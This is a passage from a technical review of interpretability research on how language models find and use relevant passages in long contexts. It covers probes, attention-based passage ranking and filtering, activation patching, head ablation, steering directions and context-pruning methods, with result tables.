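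They probed only one 3-billion-parameter model on an artificial task, and they leave open whether the same failure occurs when models answer questions about documents. *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026) reports a similar gap between hidden states and replies in models that read images of documents.

### Failures to find the passage

Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, gave models questions that require combining two documents out of 18, along with a hint that listed the numbers of those two documents. When both were in the last third of the prompt, the hint raised accuracy on the question set MuSiQue by 4.8 to 11.5 points, depending on the model. The hint should have made little difference if the models had always located the useful documents and only failed to use them. Zhang, Meng and Collier conclude that many of the failures happen because the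 model does not recognise the evidence.

The result is evidence against the general claim that models encode where the useful passage is but fail to use it when answering, though it doesn't refute that claim. The hint could have supplied a location that the hidden state lacked, or strengthened one that it already contained too weakly to affect the answer, and the experiment included no probes that could distinguish the two. The hint also narrows the search from 18 documents to two, so the researchers treat the gain as an upper estimate.

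Most of the failures remained even when the hint showed the model where to look. Qwen2.5-14B answered 27.6% of these questions correctly without the hint, so even the largest gain would leave it below 40%.

Repeating the answer itself works much better on the artificial task. When Karim and colleagues restated the right assignment every 128 tokens, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400 at a distance of 1,024 tokens. The model can therefore answer when the value is nearby, but because the reminder supplies the value again, the result doesn't show whether the hidden state already contained it.

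The models in these studies are small, and some newer and larger ones handle position much better. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school maths problem at the end or in the middle of 64,000 tokens of other maths problems with their solutions. MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems placed at the end and 8% of those placed in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 32 points lower in the middle than at the end, and three other recent models scored at most 4 points lower.

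When the surrounding problems had no solutions, however, all four newer models lost between 16 and 56 points. Among the five older models' wrong answers, 76% matched the answer to a surrounding problem when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. These models were often selecting the wrong problem to solve rather than making arithmetic errors.

A model that makes poor use of passages in the middle of its context may still retain their information. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes the pattern to the mix of tasks in training, some of which reward recalling early material and others recent material.

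### One useful passage among four or twenty

Yeh and Li's experiments with several passages are closer to ordinary retrieval. They put one useful passage in a prompt with three distracting or three random ones, in shuffled order, and compared the final hidden state of the last prompt token with its state when the useful passage was the only one. The two states nearly coincided in two-dimensional plots, whereas a distracting or random passage on its own had moved the state much further. Yeh and Li conclude that a single useful passage anchors the hidden state and that models are robust to additional distracting or random context.

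They then gave the models all 20 passages that the search system had returned, and they describe the accuracy as comparable to that with only a useful passage. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over their three models and four question sets.

| Prompt, compared with the useful passage alone | Questions the model can answer from memory | Questions it can't |
|---|---|---|
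| Three distracting passages added | −5.5 | −13.7 |
| Three random passages added | −2.1 | −2.5 |
| All 20 retrieved passages | 0.0 | −9.0 |

"Robust" fairly describes the results with 20 passages for questions that the model can answer from memory. For the others, accuracy fell in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. In a typical case, Gemma3-27B on Natural Questions answered 62.1% of these questions correctly with the useful passage alone, 47.8% with three distractors added and 53.5% with all 20 passages. This group had only 83 questions, so the individual figures are uncertain. Accuracy may have fallen less with 20 passages because the full set can include several useful ones.

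Accuracy can fall even when the hidden states stay similar. Yeh and Li trained a probe to distinguish prompts with only the useful passage from prompts that also contained distractors. On the three sets of factual questions, it was right 46% to 74% of the time, which they interpret as poor separability.

A linear probe needs a difference that many prompts share. If one distractor pulls the answer towards a wrong name and another towards a wrong date, the hidden states move in different directions, and the probe may find no common pattern even though many answers change. The hidden states did differ in some cases. On StrategyQA, a set of multi-step yes/no questions, the probe was 98% accurate for Gemma3-27B and 93% for Llama 4.

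Yeh and Li's probe tests whether distractors are present, whereas Lu and colleagues asked whether the hidden state identifies the useful passage. Yeh and Li's results therefore can't show whether, on the harder questions, the models lost track of the useful passage or located it and still answered wrongly.

Yeh and Li suggest that systems can retrieve more passages to improve the chance of including a useful one, and that some systems need less filtering. That advice is reasonable when a system would otherwise miss the useful passage. With distracting passages alone, Gemma3-27B answered 0.6% of the harder Natural Questions correctly. But people add retrieval mainly for questions that a model can't answer from memory, and on those, Gemma3-27B gave about one fewer correct answer for every seven questions when the three distractors were included.

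## Where the model attends before it answers

Lu and colleagues had to train a probe to recover the position of the useful passage from a hidden state. Attention weights offer a relevance score that needs no classifier. Adding up the weights that the last prompt token gives to the tokens of a passage $p$, and averaging over the $H$ heads of a layer, gives the passage a score:

$$s_p = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j \in p}\alpha^{(h)}_{nj}$$

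Here $n$ is the last prompt token and $\alpha^{(h)}_{nj}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to token $j$. In the Monterey example, the layer ranks the Hendrix passage first if the passage's tokens receive more of this weight than the tokens of the programme notes do.

Unlike a probe's weights, attention weights are part of the model's own computation. They also point to particular tokens, so they can identify one sentence among thousands. But they are relative because they have to add up to 1, so some passage ranks first even if all of them are useless. A probe that scores passages one at a time can classify them all as useless.

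Researchers who rank passages by attention have to choose the layer, the heads and how to combine the weights, and these choices can change the ranking. Suppose a passage of 100 tokens gets a weight of 0.002 on each token and a passage of 20 tokens gets 0.005 on each. Summing the weights puts the long passage first (0.2 against 0.1), but averaging them puts the short one first. The ranking also depends on which token the attention is measured from. *Scalable In-context Ranking with Generative Models* (2025) found that, in a Mistral model fine-tuned to pick out documents, attention from tokens near the end of the prompt, such as a colon or a closing marker, identified the right document most often.

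### Keeping the tokens that get the most attention

An early and influential use of this signal is GemFilter, a method that Shi, Ming and colleagues (2024) describe in *Discovering the Gems in Early Layers*. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, it works as follows:

1. Run only the first 13 layers over the whole prompt.
2. At layer 13, compute how strongly the last token's query vector matches the key vector of every token, and sum these scores over all heads.
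3. Keep the $k$ tokens with the highest scores.
4. Put those tokens back in their original order.
5. Run the full model on them as if they were the whole prompt.

In the GemFilter paper's main example, a prompt of 108,172 tokens contained one sentence that answered the question. GemFilter cut the prompt to 100 tokens, including the opening instruction, that sentence and the question, and the model then answered correctly. The researchers report that any layer from 13 to 19 would have worked as the filter.

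The example comes from the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence at varying depths in a long document. With GemFilter keeping 1,024 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.887 out of 1 on documents of up to 120,000 tokens, and Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, scored 0.838 on documents of up to 60,000. Both models did clearly worse when they read the whole document. So in at least some prompts, the middle of the network had located the sentence but the full run still failed to answer from it. The test is easy in one respect, because the surrounding text usually has little to do with the question and so is more like random passages than distracting ones.

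LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, is more varied, and GemFilter is roughly level with the full prompt there:

| Model | Full prompt | 1,024 tokens kept | 2,048 tokens kept | 4,096 tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.7 | 34.5 | 35.9 | 36.1 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 46.4 | 45.1 | 47.1 | 46.8 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini 3.8B | 34.6 | 32.7 | 31.7 | 33.4 |

The results behind these averages differ widely between tasks. With 2,048 tokens, Mistral Nemo gained about 5 to 7 points on the three question sets that draw on several documents. With 1,024 tokens, Llama lost 11 points on questions about stories and 4 on summaries of government reports. The loss on summaries is to be expected, since the method looks for a few decisive sentences and a summary depends on most of the text.

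The choice of filtering layer mattered a great deal between layers 12 and 13. With 1,024 tokens kept, Llama's LongBench average was 28.0 when filtering at layer 12 and 34.5 at layer 13. It stayed near 34 up to layer 25 and fell to 30.0 at layer 31. On a task of matching a summary to its paragraph, the score rose from 43 at layer 12 to 92 at layer 13. Shi, Ming and colleagues picked layer 13 because it was the first to locate the hidden sentence, so the LongBench scores are a reasonably independent check of that choice.

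### When nothing in the context is relevant

In *AttnComp*, Luo, Cao and Luo (2025) used LooGLE, a set of questions about long articles with annotations of the sentences supporting each answer. They put the question after the article and measured how much of the question tokens' attention each head gave to those sentences. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, heads in the middle layers favoured the supporting sentences more than heads in the lowest and highest layers did. Attention also covered more sentences when the evidence was spread out. In layer 14 of Llama, 80% of the attention went to 39 sentences when one sentence or paragraph was enough to answer, and to 63 when the answer required several.

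To test what happens when the context doesn't help, they then gave Llama 20 documents at a time, taken from places 1–20, 41–60 or 81–100 in the search results, or picked at random from Wikipedia. With random documents, the first token of the prompt received much more attention. Models often attend to this token when no other token is more relevant.

Luo, Cao and Luo summarise this by saying that attention to the first token rises as the context becomes less relevant, but their appendix reports little difference between the three sets of search results. Documents ranked 81–100 are presumably still on topic but much less useful than the top 20. The first token's share of attention therefore seems to distinguish random passages from retrieved ones, but not useful passages from distracting ones. When every document was irrelevant, some still received high attention.

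Their filter, also called AttnComp, corrects this with training. It runs 13 layers of Llama, then reads 16 attention heads from layer 14. It keeps the highest-scoring documents until they and the instruction at the start of the prompt account for a set share of the attention. The researchers retrained only those heads, about 0.5% of the model's parameters, so that attention goes to the useful documents, or to the instruction if there are none. Of their 8,000 training questions, 2,000 came with no relevant document.

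Before this training, the filter cut 100 documents to about a seventeenth of their length, and accuracy over five question sets was 42.3%, the same as with all the documents. Training raised accuracy to 44.2% at the same length. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote the answers instead, accuracy was 43.4% with either the trained filter or the full set of documents, so the gain depends on the model that answers. The untrained result is more relevant here because it shows that the model's existing attention could discard most of the text without lowering accuracy.

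The researchers also tried filtering at other depths without training. Accuracy was 12.4% after 7 layers, 40.9% after 15 and about 26% after 23 or 31, and they conclude that only the middle layers filter well. The result for 7 layers supports this conclusion. The model scores 24.3% with no documents, so the filter must have kept misleading ones. The results for 23 and 31 layers are harder to interpret because the filter deleted more than 99.5% of the text, which explains why accuracy was close to the score without documents. The late layers may still have ranked the documents correctly while giving most of their attention to the instruction.

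### Attention to evidence when the answer is wrong

*SelfElicit* (Liu, Amjad and colleagues, 2025) supports that reading with evidence from the deeper layers. It measures attention from the last prompt token, just before the model produces its first word. It averages the weights over all heads in a layer and over the tokens in each sentence, then divides by the average for the whole context, which removes the effect of attention lost to the first token or the instruction. A sentence that scores 600% gets six times the average attention per token.

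In Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, evidence sentences received far more attention per token than other sentences in the deeper layers. The table shows how well attention ranked evidence sentences above the rest for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one place:

| Layers read | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.59 |
| Second quarter | 0.75 |
| Third quarter | 0.92 |
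| Last quarter | 0.91 |

Using the last half of the layers gave scores of 0.85 to 0.93 across the three model families on HotpotQA and two other question sets, but only 0.69 to 0.73 on TriviaQA. For TriviaQA, Liu and colleagues counted every sentence containing a correct answer as evidence, though a model may need only one of them.

Even when the model answered wrongly, deeper layers gave the evidence much more attention than the rest of the context. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that models can identify evidence whether or not they answer correctly. In one of their examples, the model was asked which team Lars Lunde played for when it lost the 1987 European Cup Final. According to the context, he came on as a substitute when Bayern lost that final to FC Porto, but the model answered "FC Porto". It could have attended to the right sentence and taken the wrong name from it.

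The comparison uses averages, so the model may still have missed the evidence for some of the wrong answers. But models that read images show similar results. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that deeper layers attended to the right region of a picture even when the answer was wrong, and *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) found the same for text presented as an image.

SelfElicit also acts on the signal by putting markers around every sentence that scores at least half as high as the top one, telling the model that the markers show important evidence, and asking again. Llama-3.1-8B went from 58.9% to 68.5% correct on HotpotQA. Marking the whole context gave only 60.7%, so most of the gain came from marking the right sentences. Without the markers, the model evidently did not make full use of the sentences its attention scored highly. The gains were usually smaller in other models, and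 Mistral-7B did slightly worse on questions about news articles.

### Choosing heads, and the effect of shared words

Attention from all heads is a noisy measure of a passage's relevance, because many heads serve other purposes. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used about 70 labelled examples to find the heads that attend most to useful passages. It then ranked passages using only those heads, 16 of the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B. Unlike scoring with all heads, this method needs labels, though far fewer than most probes do.

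Some passages may score high whatever the question is. Jin and colleagues had tested for this by deleting the question. To correct for it, Zhang, Yin and colleagues replaced the question with "N/A", measured the attention each passage still received, and subtracted it.

The researchers compared attention with BM25, a standard formula that scores passages by the words they share with the question. On questions about long chat histories, the ten passages with the highest attention scores from selected heads included 91.8% of the useful ones, compared with 85.3% using all heads and 67.5% using BM25. The researchers had found those heads with examples from this same task. When they used the same heads to check claims about books, the top five passages included 97.0% of the useful ones, against 83.7% for BM25. Attention therefore carries information beyond shared words. The published tests of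 Jin and colleagues' probe leave open whether the probe does too.

Which heads count as relevant depends on the selection rule. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) compared three rules on Llama-3.1-8B. Of the eight heads its own rule ranked highest, none were in the top eight for copying a hidden sentence, and only three were in the top eight by Zhang, Yin and colleagues' rule. The heads its rule chose were also in lower layers. Scoring passages directly from selected heads still works in practice, as in systems such as *Re³Rank* (2026).

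### Whether attention shows that the model used a passage

*Warranted Attention* (2026) points out that a high attention weight doesn't imply that an item helps the prediction, because what the head passes on also depends on the value vector. The clearest case is the first token, which can receive a large share of the attention even though it contains nothing about the question or the passages, since no other token precedes it.

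A direct way to test whether a model uses a sentence is to delete it and measure how much the answer changes. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) did this in *Surrogate Fidelity* with yes/no questions about short texts, and tested how well attention in one open model predicts the effects of deletions in another. Different models attended to much the same sentences, with attention in one explaining a median of 90% of the variation in attention in another ($r^2$ = 0.90). But attention explained almost none of the variation in deletion effects (median $r^2$ of 0.005 or less). Deletion effects in one open model explained 40% of the variation in those in another, so attention predicted them far less well than was possible.

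This is strong evidence against using average attention to measure influence, but weaker evidence against the methods above. Deleting a sentence can push the answer towards "yes" or towards "no", and Chlenski and colleagues count these as opposite effects. Attention weights are never negative, so they could identify every influential sentence and still correlate poorly with the effects. The test also combined all the heads in the model. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) instead learned how much weight to give each head, and predicted the effect of removing sources about as well as methods that need much more computation.

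Deleting a passage can also miss its influence. If two passages say that Hendrix burned his guitar, or the model remembers it, removing one passage changes the answer little even if the model relied on that passage. *Cited but Unused* (2026) found that the effect of deleting a passage was a poor guide to whether a claim came from the context or from memory, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.54 to 0.67.

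Other evidence does connect attention with the answer. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) tested ten models on questions about a false claim that the user had just stated. In all ten, attention from the last prompt token to the claim was higher when the model went on to answer wrongly. The difference was significant in nine and remained after controlling for the claim's length. This is a correlation, and disabling heads is a stronger test. When Zhang, Yin and colleagues disabled 32 of the heads they had selected, Llama-3.1-8B almost completely lost the ability to find a hidden sentence.

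### Attention layers and probe layers

GemFilter's researchers call their filter layers "early", while Liu and colleagues credit the "deeper" ones. Much of the disagreement is in the wording:

| Study | Model | Attention from | Layers that worked well | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GemFilter | Llama-3.1-8B | Last prompt token | 13–25 of 32 | 41–78% |
| GemFilter | Mistral Nemo 12B | Last prompt token | 19 of 40 | 48% |
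| GemFilter | Phi-3.5 Mini | Last prompt token | 19 of 32 | 59% |
| AttnComp | Llama-3.1-8B | Question tokens | 14 of 32 | 44% |
| SelfElicit | Llama-3.1-8B | Last prompt token | Second half | 50–100% |

For Llama, the ranges overlap from layer 17 to layer 25. These ranges also fit Jin and colleagues' probe for Llama-3-8B, which levelled off around layer 13, the same layer as GemFilter's filter. The match may arise because the last token's hidden state can reflect whether a passage answers the question only after information from the passage has reached it. A probe at that token should therefore start to work at about the depth where attention heads begin to pick out the right text. The match is only approximate, since GemFilter needed layer 19 in Phi-3.5 Mini, which also has 32 layers.

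The best layer may also depend on the question. *AttentionRetriever* (Fu, Do and colleagues, 2026) ranked paragraphs by attention in three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, using questions that take several steps. For example, finding the population of Chicago at the time of the Great Fire requires first finding the year of the fire. In Llama-3.2-3B, the layers that ranked paragraphs well were mostly in the second half. Earlier layers did better on the paragraph for the first step, and later layers on the paragraphs that depend on it. A filter that reads a single layer could therefore keep the paragraph that dates the fire and drop the one that gives the population. However, GemFilter's gains on multi-document questions suggest that this is too rare to outweigh the benefit of a shorter prompt.

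## Changing the internal signal to see what follows

A probe may decode a distinction that the model never uses. Similarly, a listener can roughly judge a car's speed from its engine noise, but muffling the noise wouldn't slow the car down. To test whether the model uses the distinction, researchers change the signal inside the running network and keep everything else the same.

### Three runs of the same model

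Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another. An activation is any set of numbers that the network computes along the way, such as a hidden state or the output of one attention head. For the Monterey question, the procedure could look like this:

1. Clean run. The prompt contains the Hendrix passage and the question, and asks whether the passage answers the question, yes or no. The researcher saves the activation of interest.
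2. Corrupted run. The prompt is the same, except that the programme notes replace the Hendrix passage. The researcher records the output.
3. Patched run. The prompt again contains the programme notes, but the researcher overwrites one activation with the value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

In each run, the researcher subtracts the score (logit) of "no" from that of "yes" to get the logit difference, $LD$. The indirect effect is the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that the patch closes:

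$$IE = \frac{LD_{patched} - LD_{corrupted}}{LD_{clean} - LD_{corrupted}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is +2 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run. The indirect effect is then (0 + 2) / (2 + 2) = 0.5. If "yes" and "no" are the only options, the probability of "yes" is 88% in the clean run, 12% in the corrupted run and 50% in the patched run.

The indirect effects of different activations don't have to add up to 1. If one head passes a signal to another, patching either of them can close the same part of the gap. If two heads carry the signal independently, patching only one may close little of the gap.

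### Replacing a useful passage with a distracting one

Liu, Mao and Wen (2025), in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, used this procedure to study relevance judgements, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B. They sampled 100 questions each from MS MARCO, a web-search collection, and Natural Questions. They paired each question with a useful passage and an unhelpful one from the top 100 results of BM25, a word-matching formula, so the unhelpful passages were mostly distracting rather than random. They cut both passages to the length of the shorter one so that the prompts would line up token by token. This may have removed the answer from some useful passages.

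One prompt asked whether a single passage answered the question. The other asked whether the first of two passages was more relevant than the second, and the corrupted run reversed their order. The researchers patched one layer at a time, separately for the tokens of the passage, the question and the instruction, and for the last prompt token. They found three stages:

- In the early layers, patching the passage and question tokens had the largest effect. With two passages in the prompt, it reached 0.64 for the passage tokens in the very first layer.
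- In the middle layers, the instruction tokens mattered most.
- From layer 15 of 32 onwards, the effects at all these tokens fell to almost zero, and the effect at the last prompt token grew. Patching what attention contributed to that token in layer 15 gave 0.35 with a single passage.

Liu, Mao and Wen conclude that the model first extracts the content of the question and the passage, then processes it as instructed, and finally produces a verdict in the required format.

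The experiment's design makes the early stage almost inevitable. In the first layer, a passage token's activations depend on little besides the passage, so copying them from the clean run is close to pasting the useful passage back into the prompt. The effects at the question and instruction tokens are more informative, because those tokens are the same in both single-passage prompts and any difference in their activations must come from the passage before them. However, the model has to move information about a passage to the last token to answer any yes-or-no question about it, including whether it mentions a guitar. The three stages therefore show when information moves, but they don't establish that the middle layers specifically compute whether a passage is useful.

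Patching individual heads at the question tokens had the largest effects in layers 8 and 10. Patching only how strongly the question tokens attended to the passage gave similar results for each head, which suggests that these heads compare the two texts. They are at roughly the depth where Jin and colleagues' probe levelled off in the closely related Llama-3-8B. Even the strongest had an indirect effect of only about 0.1.

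At the last token, two heads stood out, one in layer 15 and one in the final layer. When the researchers used the model's own output layer to translate each head's output into words, the final-layer head consistently promoted "yes" or "no", while the words promoted by the layer-15 head looked almost random. The layer-15 head therefore probably passes on a signal that later layers turn into an answer. When the researchers asked the model in pilot tests to reply "document A" or "document B" instead, the results differed considerably only at the last token in the later layers, which supports their view that the late stage handles the answer format.

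The overall pattern was similar on Natural Questions and in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

### Switching heads off

A successful patch shows that an activation can restore the verdict, but it doesn't show that the model needs that activation. To test whether it does, Liu, Mao and Wen replaced the outputs of selected heads with their average over two prompts, one with the useful passage and one with the unhelpful passage. Averaging removes the differences between the two prompts while keeping what they have in common.

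They applied this to the yes-or-no judgements and to a ranking task, in which the model reordered the top 20 search results for a different set of questions. The ranking score, NDCG@10, is 1 when the top ten places are in perfect order. The search system's own order scored 0.51.

| Heads switched off | F1, one passage | F1, two passages | Ranking, one passage at a time | Ranking, in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
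| None | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 80 at random | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 20 with the largest effects at passage tokens | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 20 with the largest effects at question tokens | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 20 with the largest effects at instruction tokens | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 20 with the largest effects at the last token | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| All four groups, 80 heads | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

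Switching off 80 selected attention heads out of the model's 1,024 reduced its yes-or-no judgements to chance and removed almost all the improvement in ranking. Switching off 80 random heads changed little. The ranking result is more convincing, because the yes-or-no test seems to repeat the questions the researchers used to select the heads.

The heads at the last token mattered most, but some of them apparently produce the "yes" or "no". Without those heads, the model might still distinguish the passages but be unable to report the difference. Removing the 20 passage-token heads made almost no difference, and Liu, Mao and Wen suggest other components hold the same information. They also note that the heads they found may not be sufficient for the task.

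### Moving a criterion from one prompt to another

Those experiments changed the passage and kept the question. Sen Sharma and colleagues instead changed what the model was looking for, without changing the list, by intervening on filter heads, which pick matching items from short lists. They ran Llama-70B on a prompt that asked for the fruit in a list and saved the query vectors that these heads computed at the end of the prompt. They then ran a prompt that asked for the vehicle in a different list, which also contained a fruit, and replaced the heads' query vectors with the saved ones. The model usually chose the fruit in the second list.

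Their causality score is the share of prompts in which the item that fits the transplanted criterion becomes the most probable item on the list. The researchers identified the heads using only questions about types of object, then tested the same heads with other criteria:

| Criterion | Causality score |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 0.863 |
| Person's profession | 0.836 |
| Country of a landmark | 0.576 |
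| Person's nationality | 0.504 |
| Word that rhymes with another | 0.041 |

The same number of random heads scored 0. These scores cover only prompts that the model had answered correctly without any patching.

To check whether the saved vectors contained the criterion or the answer, such as "peach", the researchers took them from prompts whose lists contained no fruit, and the score was still 0.80. When they added the vectors for "fruit" and "vehicle" together, in 65% of cases the model chose the one item in a new list that was either a fruit or a vehicle.

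The failure on rhymes suggests these heads select by meaning rather than sound. They also seem to depend on what the model has already computed about each item. When the prompt began by telling the model to recall the people's nationalities, the score for nationality rose from 0.504 to 0.625. If the same holds for passages, a model that reads the question last can select passages only by properties it has already extracted from them.

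### When the question comes first

Transplanting the criterion had almost no effect when the question came before the list, because the model then mainly used its other strategy, marking each item as matching or not while reading it.

Sen Sharma and colleagues erased the internal signal by replacing each item's hidden states with those of the same word in a neutral text with no question. Accuracy dropped from 100% to 46% when the question came before the items, but only to 96% when it came after them.

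They also planted a mark on a wrong item. Suppose the question asks for the fruit and the list includes a bus. They copied the hidden states of "bus" from a run in which the question asked for a vehicle, and took every other item's hidden states from runs in which that item was not the answer. In one layer, they also replaced the hidden states at the end of the prompt with those from a run that asked for, say, an animal. When they made this last replacement in an early or middle layer, the model consistently chose the bus, which was neither a fruit nor an animal. When the question came after the list, planting a mark made almost no difference.

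The two strategies run side by side. Query vectors saved from question-first prompts still worked in about 40% of question-last prompts.

At least for short lists when the question comes first, a probe on the items' own tokens could detect a signal that affects the model's choice.

### From yes or no to an answer

Both experiments differ from retrieval-augmented generation. Liu, Mao and Wen asked the model to judge a passage, while a retrieval system asks it to answer a question. Jin and colleagues found that their probe barely improved when the prompt asked for a relevance judgement, which suggests that the same information is available whether the model is judging or answering. This doesn't show that the same heads use the information, and in Llama-70B, picking an item from a list and checking whether one is present depended on different heads.

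The list experiments also leave out a step that prose requires. A model has to combine several sentences to work out that the Hendrix passage answers the question, whereas "peach" is a fruit whatever else is in the list.

In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) intervened while three models of up to 8 billion parameters answered questions about a short passage. They had changed the answer in each passage, for example by putting Seattle's Space Needle in New York. Copying the activations of about 10 attention heads at the last prompt token from a corrupted run into the clean one reduced the average probability of the passage's answer to below 5%. When the models instead answered from memory, the heads that normally locate the answer in the passage still attended to it strongly. Each prompt contained only one passage, so the models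 never had to choose among several.

In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B prompts with one useful passage and 19 unhelpful ones. It answered 59% of the questions correctly. The researchers then took the 20 attention heads (of 672) that normally attended most to the useful passage and changed the share of attention they gave it. At the strongest setting, a head that had given the passage 20% of its attention would give it 85%. Accuracy rose to 91.6%, higher than the 84.7% the model reached with the useful passage alone. When they removed almost all of these heads' attention to the useful passage, accuracy fell to 32.0%, close to the 27.6% with only unhelpful passages.

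This is strong evidence that, in a crowded prompt, the answer depends on how much these heads attend to the useful passage. But the researchers had to specify which passage was useful, so the experiment doesn't show that the model identifies it on its own.

Zhu and colleagues avoided using labels at that stage by training vectors to add to the heads' query and key vectors. This raised accuracy to 67.1% at the best strength. The added vectors shifted attention from the first token of the prompt to the useful passage, but they didn't reduce attention to the unhelpful ones. The training examples contained only the useful passage, so training probably produced vectors that make the heads attend to passages in general.

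A model can also be distracted without misjudging which passage is useful. According to *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), language models give a higher score to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. Setting the outputs of certain attention heads to zero greatly reduced this effect and brought the output close to what the model would produce without the distracting text. If the programme notes mention The Who, the name could become more probable just because it appears there.

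### Adding or removing a probe's direction

None of these experiments changes the signal a usefulness probe measures. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and moving a hidden state along that direction raises or lowers the probe's score. If the model uses this signal, adding the direction should make it treat a distracting passage as useful, and removing the direction should make the model worse at telling useful passages from distracting ones. Nobody appears to have published this test for a probe trained on useful and distracting passages. Bernardelle and colleagues, for example, decode relevance from hidden states but don't alter them.

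The closest experiments concern whether a question is answerable. Slobodkin and colleagues erased information about answerability from Flan-UL2's hidden states, but only in the last layer, which is close to editing the reply itself.

Lavi and colleagues added the direction from their answerability detector near the middle of the network. At full strength, this made the models decline 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting the direction lowered those figures to 19.4% and 2.0%. The direction affects whether the models decline, as expected, since the researchers selected it for that effect. It doesn't make the models better at judging whether the passage contains the answer.

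*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) found a similar problem when it probed Qwen3-8B for whether particular files were locked. In four of the settings tested, adding the probe's direction for one file shifted the model's answer about that file more than any of 24 random directions did. But it also shifted the answers about other files, by 0.68 to 1.23 times as much. Measuring only the target file would have made the direction look specific to that file.

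Removing a direction has a different problem, which *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates with a hidden state that stores the same label in two places. If a probe reads only one of them and a researcher deletes that one, the probe fails, but a new probe can read the label from the other. In small models trained on tasks such as tracking nested brackets, new probes recovered the original accuracy in every case Jiang checked. A researcher therefore can't tell whether the model needs the information by checking for a large drop in its performance.

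Jiang's remedy is to keep removing directions until no linear probe beats chance, then compare the drop in performance with the drop from removing the same number of random directions. In one model, removing a single direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%, but removing the full set eliminated nearly all accuracy.

To test whether the model uses its signal for usefulness, a researcher could start with prompts that contain only the programme notes and the question. Adding the probe's direction should make the model more likely to take an answer from the notes, and adding random directions should not. Counting refusals wouldn't be enough, because a direction that only made the model more willing to answer would also reduce them. In prompts with the Hendrix passage, removing every direction that reveals usefulness should lower accuracy by more than removing random ones.

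Prompts with several passages are harder to test. A probe trained on one passage at a time gives a single result at the last token, and changing the signal there doesn't target a particular passage. If the question came first, researchers could change the signal at one passage's tokens and see whether the model starts to answer from that passage.

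## Removing context on the strength of internal signals

A system can act on an internal signal by editing the prompt instead of a hidden state. It deletes the passages that score badly, and the model answers from the rest. Jin and colleagues built such a system, Early Noise Dropping (END), around their probe.

If deleting context based on an internal signal improves answers, some of the deleted text was harming them and the signal was good enough to find it. That doesn't mean the model itself uses the signal. A model that made full use of it would already ignore distracting passages, so deleting them would help little.

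### END step by step

1. Split the context into passages, attach the question to each, and run them in parallel through the first 13 layers of the model.
2. Score each passage with the probe and keep the 30% with the highest scores.
3. Join the remaining passages into one prompt and run the whole model on it from the first layer.

Jin and colleagues compared END with two alternatives. One gives the model all the passages at once. The other asks the model whether each passage contains the answer, then has it answer from the passages it accepted. The table gives accuracy for the password questions and F1 (here, word overlap with the reference answer) for the rest, all out of 100.

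| Model | Question set | All passages | Model judges each passage | END |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Passwords, four shared attributes | 7 | 20 | 68 |
| Llama-3-8B | Natural Questions, easy | 69.4 | 70.7 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Natural Questions, hard | 58.2 | 58.7 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 37.8 | 37.6 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Passwords, four shared attributes | 52 | 89 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions, easy | 70.2 | 60.1 | 67.8 |
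| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions, hard | 55.4 | 54.7 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 35.7 | 36.4 | 36.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Passwords, four shared attributes | 25 | 90 | 78 |
| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions, easy | 61.8 | 48.4 | 57.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions, hard | 48.6 | 45.7 | 47.9 |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 35.6 | 37.3 | 37.2 |

END helps most on the password task. For Llama, the probe kept the right passage 99% of the time, so filtering mistakes can explain only about one of the 32 points of accuracy still missing. The other errors arise when the model chooses among the three or four near-identical passwords that remain after filtering.

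On the real questions, END beat the full prompt in five of nine comparisons and lost in four, with an average gain of 0.3 points. The improvement of over 10% that Jin and colleagues report in their introduction therefore depends on the results with passwords. The largest gains on real questions, 3.3 and 3.7 points, came with the hard distractors of Natural Questions. The easy distractors did less harm to begin with, and two of the three models scored lower with END than with the full prompt.

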